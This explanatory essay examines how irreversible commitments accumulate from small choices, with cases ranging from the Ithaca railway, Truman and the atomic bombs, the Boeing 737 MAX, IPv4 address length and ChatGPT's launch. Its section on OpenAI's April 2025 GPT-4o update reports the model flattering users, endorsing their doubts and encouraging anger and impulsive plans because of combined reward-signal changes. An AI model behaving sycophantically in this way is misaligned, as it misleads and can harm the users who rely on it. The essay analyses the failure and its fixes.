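# How Major Commitments in Frontier AI Build Up from Small Decisions

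## What it means for an outcome to be decided

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Within a few years, these companies, their investors and their customers have taken on some very large commitments. A commitment is a course of action that has become hard or impossible to reverse, whether or not anyone chose it. The scale of spending on new models is one, and the habit of letting AI systems work for long stretches without supervision may be becoming another. People chose some commitments knowingly. Others appear to have built up from small decisions, which are choices made for a limited purpose without weighing the larger outcome they contribute to. Drift is a large change in a practice or standard that happens through small steps, without anyone deciding on the total change.

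An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or running programs. A company releases a model with open weights when it publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it must adopt if it finds them.

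Whether anyone decided to make a commitment matters partly for assigning blame, but also for working out how to challenge it. If someone made the choice, opponents can argue with that person. If nobody did, they have no one to persuade, and the remedy has to be a rule or review that covers the small decisions as a whole. The question is also easy to get wrong, because people who dislike an outcome tend to assume that someone intended it, while those who brought it about have reason to describe it as something that happened to them.

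### Small choices and their sum

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, described the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name. His example was a passenger railway that, in the 1950s, was the only way to reach Ithaca in all seasons and weather. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* recounts that the train was slow and uncomfortable, and that people who could go by car, bus or plane often did. The line did not earn enough, so the railway closed it, to the dismay of the commuters who had been staying away.

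Neither side had behaved foolishly. The trouble was that their choices differed in size. A traveler chooses how to make one trip, while the railway has to decide whether to run trains at all for many years, with only ticket sales to go by. Ticket sales don't measure the value people place on having a train available when snow closes the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 residents would each pay $20 a year for that assurance, on top of any tickets they buy, and that the line loses $15,000 a year. A levy of $15 each would keep the line open and leave every resident $5 better off, so all of them should vote for it. But there is no such vote, and each resident decides only whether to take the slow train this Friday. Anyone who takes it bears all the discomfort of the trip, and one extra fare won't save the line. So they drive, and the town loses a service worth $20,000 a year to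 it that would have cost $15,000 a year to keep.

Kahn gave the example of 100 consumers who each choose option x, which the market adds up into outcome X. It does not follow that the same 100 people would have voted for X if given the chance. It is hard to say how far Ithaca supports this, because people could mourn the train without paying anything to keep it, and some of them might well have voted against a levy. Kahn claims only that nobody can infer the result of such a vote from the number of trips people took.

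Kahn's travelers were strangers to one another, but something similar happens inside organizations, among people whose job is supposedly to decide. Carol Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports on interviews with 155 high-level officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States about how they used social science research. In trial interviews, Weiss and her colleagues at Columbia University asked officials to describe the kinds of decisions they made. The question caused so much discomfort that the team replaced it with one about "the main functions of your job". One question in the final version still contained the word "decision", and people kept objecting. "Let's leave decisions out and talk about action," one of them told the interviewer. The officials were bureau chiefs, division directors and heads of hospitals. They recommended,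 conferred, drew up budgets and wrote guidelines, but many of them did not believe that they decided anything.

Federal officials said the decisions were made by Congress, which passed the laws and set the appropriations. State officials saw themselves as passing along federal money that came with rules attached. By the time the money reached local directors, it carried so many rules that they saw little latitude left. Agency heads often seemed to be rubber-stamping an accommodation that the offices below them had already reached.

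Weiss called the process decision accretion. Someone writes a memo, answers an inquiry or edits a draft regulation. Each step seems to have small consequences, but over time the steps close off the alternatives. In one of her examples, a local program asks a federal agency what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Programs in three more cities call within a few weeks, the staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. Other policies are side effects of decisions made for different reasons. A state agency short of office space moves to a suburb with poor public transit and ends up with fewer inner-city employees, while its own equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff.

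The interviews are good evidence that senior officials do not see themselves as making decisions, but weaker evidence that nobody decided. Weiss had set out to study the use of research, and she gives no count of the officials who denied making decisions, only that there were "a great many". Officials may also have reasons to play down their own power, and Weiss herself noticed that people at every level were more conscious of the limits on their authority than of the latitude they had.

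Management scholars have a more neutral vocabulary for the same thing. In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), Henry Mintzberg and James Waters treated a strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, whether or not anyone planned it. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that the organization carries out what its leaders intended. A perfectly deliberate strategy requires that the leaders had precise intentions, that practically everyone in the organization shared them, and that nothing outside interfered. A strategy is emergent when the pattern appears without an intention behind it, or in spite of one. Mintzberg and Waters expected both pure forms to be rare. They did not regard emergence as a defect, because an organization that tries something, watches the result and carries on with what works is learning, and a plan that fixed everything in advance would prevent that.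 Drift is therefore not always a malfunction, and the small steps that lead to a bad commitment are usually hard to distinguish, at the time, from the ones that lead to a good one.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the distinction tends to come too late. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission on the motor car, in the first decade of the twentieth century, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He advised people to stop relying on foresight and to prefer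 choices they can easily correct later, before lock-in. Lock-in is the state in which leaving a course is harder than staying on it, even if another course would have been better.

### The four questions

"Decided", then, runs together several things that can come apart. Weiss's officials acted without thinking of themselves as choosing. Kahn's travelers chose, but never compared the outcomes that mattered to them. On Collingridge's account, the people who could still do otherwise cannot foresee the effects, and those who can see the effects have lost the option. Four questions keep these apart. Did someone with authority over the outcome:

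1. choose it? Letting a plan go ahead counts as choosing, provided that the person knew of the plan and could have stopped it.
2. foresee the larger outcome, beyond the next step?
3. compare it with an alternative?
4. still have a real option to do otherwise? A legal power to say no is not enough if nobody could have used it without ruinous cost.

An outcome is *decided* when the answer to all four questions is yes for the same person or body at the same time. It is *decided for a smaller purpose* when someone with authority made a real choice that led to the outcome, but made it to settle a narrower question, and so did not foresee the whole outcome or never compared it with an alternative. It is *not decided* when nobody with authority chose it, or when the choice came so late that they could only approve it.

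Even in a simple case, whether an outcome was decided depends on whose decision is in question. The railway company decided to close the Ithaca line, while the people of Ithaca decided only how to travel. The company had the accounts, could see what closure meant, and could have kept running the line at a loss. Foresight and freedom also vary in degree, so two careful people can disagree about whether a particular outcome was decided, as historians have for decades over the next case.

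### The atomic bombing of Japan

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Most people would call this the plainest example of one man's decision. Louis Morton, in a study that the U.S. Army (1957) included in its official history, wrote that President Harry Truman leaned heavily on his advisers but that the final decision was "his and his alone". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted at length by the blog Isegoria (2025). In the same passage he praised Truman for having "personally determined the course" of the operation, and he apparently saw no conflict between the two descriptions.

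Did Truman decide to use the atomic bomb? He never signed an order to do so. According to Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, the closest thing to a presidential directive is an order of July 25, 1945, from the acting Army chief of staff to the commander of the strategic air forces. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, personally approved the order, and Truman almost certainly discussed it. When Truman became president on April 12, after Franklin Roosevelt died, he barely knew that the project existed. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, argued that he inherited advisers from Roosevelt who treated the use of the bomb as "an operating assumption" and no longer a question.

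Still, Truman knew what was coming. On July 24 Stimson showed him a telegram with the expected dates, and Truman replied, by Stimson's account, that he was "highly delighted". He made a choice if letting a known plan go ahead counts as one. Historians who deny that he chose generally have a stricter meaning in mind. In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Burr (2005) asks whether Truman made a decision "in a robust sense". He contrasts Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who held that Truman made "a real decision" between forms of diplomacy and warfare, with Bernstein and Robert Norris, who held that he merely declined to override earlier plans. The two camps largely agree that Truman assented, and much of their dispute is about whether declining to intervene counts as deciding.

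The newest work has changed the picture of what Truman foresaw. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make, which was about Kyoto. The committee of officers and scientists that picked the targets had put Kyoto, the old imperial capital, at the top of its list. Stimson refused to have it bombed and took the matter to Truman, who backed him. On July 25 Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". The target was Hiroshima, a city full of civilians. On this reading, Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base, when the choice was between two cities. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein dates Truman's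 discovery of the truth to August 8, two days after the attack.

Truman may not have expected a second bomb so soon either. Wellerstein points out in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* that the July 24 telegram gave dates for bombs "of tested type", one around August 6 and the next around August 24. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was ready at almost the same time as the first of these and was dropped on Hiroshima.

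There are strong objections to this reading. Wellerstein himself notes that most scholars do not take the diary entry as a sincere statement of what Truman believed. On April 25, Stimson had handed Truman a memorandum, quoted by Bernstein, which explained that the new weapon could destroy a whole city. On June 6, Stimson also reported to him the recommendations of the Interim Committee, the group of officials and scientists that advised on the bomb, whose members had agreed on a target among workers' houses. But the April briefing lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Truman complained during it that he did not like to read papers, so perhaps he never absorbed the point. What his advisers told him does not settle what he foresaw. Still, the evidence that he was ignorant comes largely from his own diary and later remarks, and a man about to authorize such a thing has motives for writing that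 the target is military, so the documents can only make his ignorance doubtful.

Morton and Malloy seem at first to contradict each other on whether alternatives were compared. Morton recounts a debate in which scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the bomb first on a desert or a barren island. In a poll of more than 150 of them, about two thirds favored a preliminary demonstration of some kind. Stimson referred these views to a panel of four leading physicists, which reported on June 16 that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The objections to a demonstration were that the bomb might fail to go off, that Japan might move prisoners of war into the area, and that only two bombs would be available by August. Malloy finds no evidence that any high-level American authority ever considered whether to use the bomb, only that they argued about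 how, where and when to use it.

Both accounts can be true. Advisers did briefly weigh a demonstration as an alternative to destroying a city; the Interim Committee discussed it informally over lunch on May 31. Not using the bomb at all was a different alternative, and Morton too writes that no responsible official ever questioned that the country would use the bomb if it had one. Wellerstein maintains on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that nobody raised even the question of a demonstration with Truman. So Truman, who alone had the authority to choose among all the alternatives, apparently did not compare any of them, though his advisers compared some.

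Roosevelt had come nearer to it in September 1944, when he asked his scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush, whether the United States should use the bomb against the Japanese or only threaten to. Bush answered that the question could wait for quite some time, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein finds no sign that Roosevelt raised it again with Bush or with Stimson. The exchange fits Collingridge's dilemma closely. In 1944 the question was open and seemed premature. By the following May, the Army had trained a bomber squadron, and the engineers at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had spent more than a year on a design that would do its greatest damage to the light buildings of a Japanese city. Groves wrote that the government had been "in no way committed" to using atomic weapons when the work began, and became more committed as it put in money and effort.

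Truman plainly had the legal power to refuse. Bernstein argues that he was much less free in practice, because he had succeeded a president whom he and much of the country revered, he depended on that president's advisers, and the project had cost $2 billion. These pressures would have made refusing hard, but they fall well short of showing that it was impossible, and nobody has found a case where Truman tried to slow the plan down and could not.

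Truman assented to the use of the bomb against Japan, though it is doubtful how far he foresaw it. He did not compare it with any alternative, and he had a real if uncomfortable option to refuse. He therefore decided it for a smaller purpose, which was to carry on with Roosevelt's plan and end the war soon. Morton is right that the authority, and so the responsibility, was Truman's alone, and Groves is right about how Truman used that authority. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* likens this to what the political scientist Warner Schilling called deciding "without actually choosing", the presidential habit of making the smallest decision the moment allows to keep other options open.

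By contrast, nobody at Stimson's level or above decided to aim the bombs at the middle of cities. On May 28 the target committee agreed to disregard the location of industrial areas and to try to place the first bomb in the center of the chosen city. Three days later Stimson, who detested the bombing of civilians, accepted a different kind of target, "a vital war plant" with workers' houses closely around it. Malloy writes that Groves knew of the discrepancy and did not correct him. The air crews later picked their own aiming points for their effect on the city as a whole. The people who understood this plan lacked the authority to settle the policy. Stimson had that authority as Secretary of War, but he approved a plan that nobody carried out.

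Whether the bombing of Nagasaki was decided depends on whose decision is meant. The order of July 25 directed the Air Force to deliver additional bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready, so the second attack needed no further instruction from Washington. Groves had estimated that ending the war would take two bombs, and he had planned accordingly. He and the officers above him decided on a second bomb in the full sense. If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not know it was coming. Horgan (2026), in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, quotes Wellerstein's summary that the bombings stemmed from "an accumulation of smaller decisions" together with a nearly universal assumption that the weapons would be used. That summary seems fair overall, but some of the smaller decisions, above all Stimson's refusal of Kyoto as a target, were also decisions in the full sense.

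On August 10 Groves reported that another bomb would be ready to use within about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. By then he knew what the bomb did to a city, and he had generals around him who wanted to continue. He also had less to lose by stopping than he would have had in July, since Japan had that day offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor. But stopping took only an instruction, which the Army obeyed.

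## Changes tested one at a time that fail in combination

Stimson approved an aiming point that nobody used, because Groves, who knew how the pieces of the plan fitted together, did not correct him. Companies that keep changing a complicated product face a more routine version of this problem. Their staff test each change by itself and find it acceptable, but combining the changes can still produce a product that nobody would have approved.

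This can happen because changes affect one another. An interaction is the extra effect, good or bad, that two changes have together beyond what each has alone. Leaving aside effects that appear only when three or more changes meet,

total effect = sum of the single effects + sum of the pair interactions.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n changes, so five changes have 10 pairs and ten changes have 45.

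Suppose a company allows a product 10 points of risk and is considering five changes. Each change adds 1 point when testers try it alone, and each pair adds a further 0.8 when combined. The five changes add 5 points and the ten pairs add 8, so the total is 13, which is over the limit. A reviewer who added up the five individual test results would expect only 5.

Testing each change on the product as it stands after the previous one helps a little. The five steps then measure 1, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2 points. Even the last is well below the limit of 10, although it takes the total from 8.8 to 13. To see that total, the reviewer has to measure every version against a fixed baseline, the original product, rather than against last month's version.

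Small changes can add up without interacting, but in this example it would take eleven of them to break the limit. Interactions can also be negative, as when two changes correct the same fault, and probably most pairs of changes hardly affect each other. Tests of single changes don't show which pairs matter. The company can't test every combination either, since ten optional changes make 1,024 possible versions, but it only has to test the version it means to release. That test covers all the interactions at once, provided that it measures the right thing and someone acts on the result.

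### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this was one in a series of major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, of which the company had made five since May 2024. For each update, staff often tested many minor adjustments to the training separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated that model for launch.

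Part of the training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. They weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, while users' ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

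Suppose, using invented figures, that the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings favor the flattering one by 3 points. If the thumbs ratings get a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points. A second change that takes a quarter of the weight from the main signal and favors flattery just as strongly would, on its own, give the same result. With both changes, the main signal has only half the weight, so the flattering answer wins by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points and training pushes the model toward flattery.

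OpenAI gave no figures for the separate effects, so its diagnosis is plausible but not established. OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, pointed to another component, the system message, which is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before a conversation starts. In a post quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, he wrote that the update first went out with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

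OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, so interactions between the changes may explain why it became sycophantic but not why it reached the public. Results generally looked good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking with the model, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

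OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective doubts or launch it based on the numbers. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

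A New York Times investigation that November, as summarized by The Decoder, gave a less flattering account of the launch. It reported that the A/B tests favored a version called "HH" internally because users came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic to release, but management approved it anyway because of the engagement figures. OpenAI says that some testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company has an obvious reason to describe the warning as vague. But in both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's behavior had doubts, and managers knew of them when they chose to launch.

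The investigation, reprinted in The Star, also makes it harder to attribute every problem to the combination of April changes. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those conversations came before the update, so restoring the previous version undid the April changes but did not necessarily restore a sound model.

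OpenAI could at least roll back its changes without knowing which one was at fault, because it had released them all as one version. Anthropic had a harder time in the spring of 2026, after users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, was getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes. The first, on March 4, lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20. Their overlap made each change harder to find, though nothing here shows that the changes made each other worse.

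### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said it would block a launch over behavior such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add an optional early testing phase, give testers' impressions more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

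OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy at its next major release. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This addresses the problem directly, but a model trained against a measure tends to do well on similar measures, so the offline score is somewhat less convincing and the drop in real traffic is better evidence.

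In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets, including one for emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new Instant model scored 0.945 on that test, where higher is better, down from 0.986 for the October version it replaced. The Thinking model's score fell from 0.812 to 0.785. OpenAI launched both models and said it was investigating. It noted that the Instant model was still far better than the August version, which scored 0.688.

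That launch did not clearly break the promise. The declines were slight, the tests used deliberately hard conversations, and the Thinking model improved in early measurements on real traffic. But the addendum gives no score that would have stopped the launch, and no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy in its safety chapter either, though the company may still test for it.

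By September 2026 OpenAI had behavior tests that could block a model, but they addressed a different danger. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after concluding that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. The promise to give more weight to testers' doubts is the most relevant to what went wrong in April 2025, but a system card is unlikely to show whether OpenAI kept it, because it reports models' scores rather than how managers weighed a warning.

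### The software on the Boeing 737 MAX

OpenAI tested the combined changes and launched them despite some testers' doubts, but Boeing's engineers never properly assessed the combination that brought down two of its airliners. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how this happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is severe, but it draws on internal emails and interviews with the managers in charge.

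The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that dated from 1967. To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines, which had to be mounted further forward and higher because the 737 sits low to the ground. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one maneuver required for certification, pilots felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

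As first designed, MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force exceeded set values, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so in March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

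MCAS's greater power was dangerous mainly because the system relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had put an earlier version of MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

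On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, where MCAS activated four times. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations that the pilot did not counter.

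An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the redesigned system's new low-speed role. In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation within about four seconds, as they would a familiar fault called a runaway stabilizer. But a failed sensor also sets off several other alarms, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not examined their combined effect on the crew in either its safety assessment or its simulator tests.

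Boeing staff raised questions about parts of the problem more than once, but they answered them by considering one fault at a time. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague doubted it, but added that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the plane badly out of trim, which is what later happened. At a meeting on June 22, staff decided that they did not need to redesign the system for a false sensor reading. They called the changes they did make minimal and ordered no extra flight tests.

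Different people held the facts that would have shown the danger together:

| Fact | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Engineers, and at least four Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator | The regulator, the airlines, and the two managers who approved the redesign |
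| MCAS relied on one sensor at a time | Engineers working on the system | Michael Teal, the chief project engineer |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | Engineers and test pilots | Teal |
| The March 2016 redesign | Teal, program head Keith Leverkuhn, and some of the regulator's staff | The official who agreed to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual |

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was no better placed to put the facts together. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated those too in the last few months before certifying the plane in March 2017. The international panel concluded that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its significance hard to recognize.

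Some of that fragmentation was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim because, according to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On March 30, 2016, about three hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed had not heard about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner had.

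Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in test flights. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. Both points may well be true, and they are evidence against simple concealment. They also suggest that a company could follow the required process, as Teal insisted Boeing had, without anyone assessing the finished system as a whole.

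### Who decided

OpenAI's managers used their authority over the April launch, weighing it against holding the update back. They could realistically have refused, since the previous version was still available and no users had yet grown attached to the new one. But it is doubtful whether they foresaw what they were releasing. If they were warned only that the model felt slightly off, they chose the sycophantic model merely as an update that users seemed to like. If testers told them it was sycophantic, as the New York Times reported, the launch comes close to being a decision in the full sense, though perhaps nobody foresaw how strongly the model would affect some users.

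At Boeing, Teal and Leverkuhn chose the redesign, and they could have chosen otherwise. The plane was a year from certification, Boeing had already built a version with two sensors for the tanker, and after the crashes it began changing the 737 MAX to use both. But Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test, so he could not have foreseen the danger or compared the design with a safer one. He and Leverkuhn chose the more powerful MCAS only to fix the handling near a stall. Nobody with authority over the whole aircraft decided to let MCAS push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. The employees who agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS knew what they were choosing and why, but they were deciding how to describe the system, not how it would work.

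A review that considered the sensor, the system's new power and the pilots' reaction times together might have caught the fault in MCAS. OpenAI had something close to such a review, but its managers overrode the part that worked.

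## Trial releases that become permanent services

Boeing's engineers, and OpenAI's staff in April 2025, were reviewing products that everyone expected to stay in use. A trial usually gets a lighter review, which is reasonable because it will have few users, its makers expect to end it soon, and they run it to find faults they could not find before release. The lower standard becomes a problem only if the trial doesn't end.

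A trial can continue without anyone deciding to continue it. Someone approves a release under the standard that suits a trial. People outside the organization then write software that relies on it, give up whatever they used before, or get attached to it. Ending the trial would now hurt them, and the harm grows with every new user even if the organization does nothing more. The makers may have planned a proper review before launching the "real" version, but that launch may never happen because the trial version is already widely used.

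### The internet's 32-bit addresses

A device needs an address to send and receive data over the internet. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, which allows 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. Vint Cerf settled on that length in 1977, when he managed the internet research program at DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency.

Engineers had argued throughout 1976 about how long addresses should be. In an email to a list of network operators, Cerf (2010) recalled proposals for 32 bits, 128 bits and variable lengths. He thought 128 bits wasteful, and variable-length addresses would have made computers do extra work on every packet of data. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, added that he had not wanted another round of building and testing a new packet format. The 32-bit length rested on a rough estimate. Computerworld reports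 that the team guessed there were 128 countries and allowed for two networks in each, with 16 million computers per network. That takes 8 bits for the network and 24 for the computer.

IPv4's 32-bit address space seemed ample for an experiment, and Cerf expected to design a production version if the experiment succeeded. "We sort of neglected that step," he wrote in *IPv4 address size debate* (2009). He was looking back more than 30 years, and the explanation is convenient for him. In 1974 he and Robert Kahn had written that room for 256 networks "seems sufficient for the foreseeable future", which does not sound like a description of a temporary design. Still, Cerf has told the story consistently and has always said that the choice was his.

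By his account, the internet began operating in 1983. He had thought of the address length as provisional, but he left DARPA late in 1982 and was no longer in charge when it became permanent. By 1990 engineers could see that the addresses would run out. Lengthening them would have meant modifying each of the many operating systems then in use, so engineers looked for ways to stretch the supply.

One of these is network address translation, which lets many devices share a public address. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion addresses. A device behind a shared address can start a connection but cannot receive one from a device it hasn't contacted, and Huston observes that services which don't work under that restriction have fallen out of use.

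The lasting remedy is a newer protocol, IPv6, which uses the 128-bit addresses that Cerf turned down. A device with only an IPv4 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv6 address. A network that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep IPv4 running, or pay for translation between the two, until nearly everyone else has switched. Like Kahn's travelers, each operator bears the full cost of its choice and gains little by switching alone.

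The registries' central pool of free IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that on March 28, 2026, 50.10 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6, the first time the share had passed half. The share was 73 percent in France and 10 percent in Spain. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42 percent, because APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its number of internet users. Google's figure was about 20 percent in 2018. At that pace the other half would take 13 more years, though the last networks to move may well be the slowest.

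APNIC disputes that this is a failure. Operators that had already paid for IPv4 equipment sensibly kept using it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio built on IPv6 from the start. The internet did keep working, which counts in the improvisers' favor. But because of the address length Cerf chose for a test, operators now run two addressing systems side by side and will probably do so for many years.

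Cerf weighed the alternatives and had the authority to choose any of them. He did not foresee a worldwide commercial network, so he chose 32-bit addresses for a smaller purpose, and nobody decided that the production internet should use them.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. Sam Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in his launch post (quoted in Willison, 2025). Inside the company it was called a "low-key research preview". Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to an account in The Atlantic (reproduced in Willison, 2023). Some who did know bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users in five days.

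The team that released ChatGPT expected to shut it down. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky (*Nick Turley*) that after months of prototyping he gave the team 10 days to ship something. They released ChatGPT just before the holidays, planning to come back, look at the data "and then wind it down". He said on another podcast, BG2Pod, that ChatGPT was free at first because it was a demo that was meant to close after a month.

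OpenAI held the ChatGPT demo to the same safety standard as its previous models. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of the people responsible, who had thought that standard was high enough. They had asked colleagues and outside groups to try to make the model misbehave, and had let trusted users try it early. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the model's unwanted answers were all of kinds that GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, also gave. Software developers already had access to GPT-3.5. She said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

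That was a reasonable comparison of one model's answers with another's, but it left out the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each week. That would be one person a week with 100,000 users, the highest guess in the betting pool, and 10,000 people a week with a billion users of the same model.

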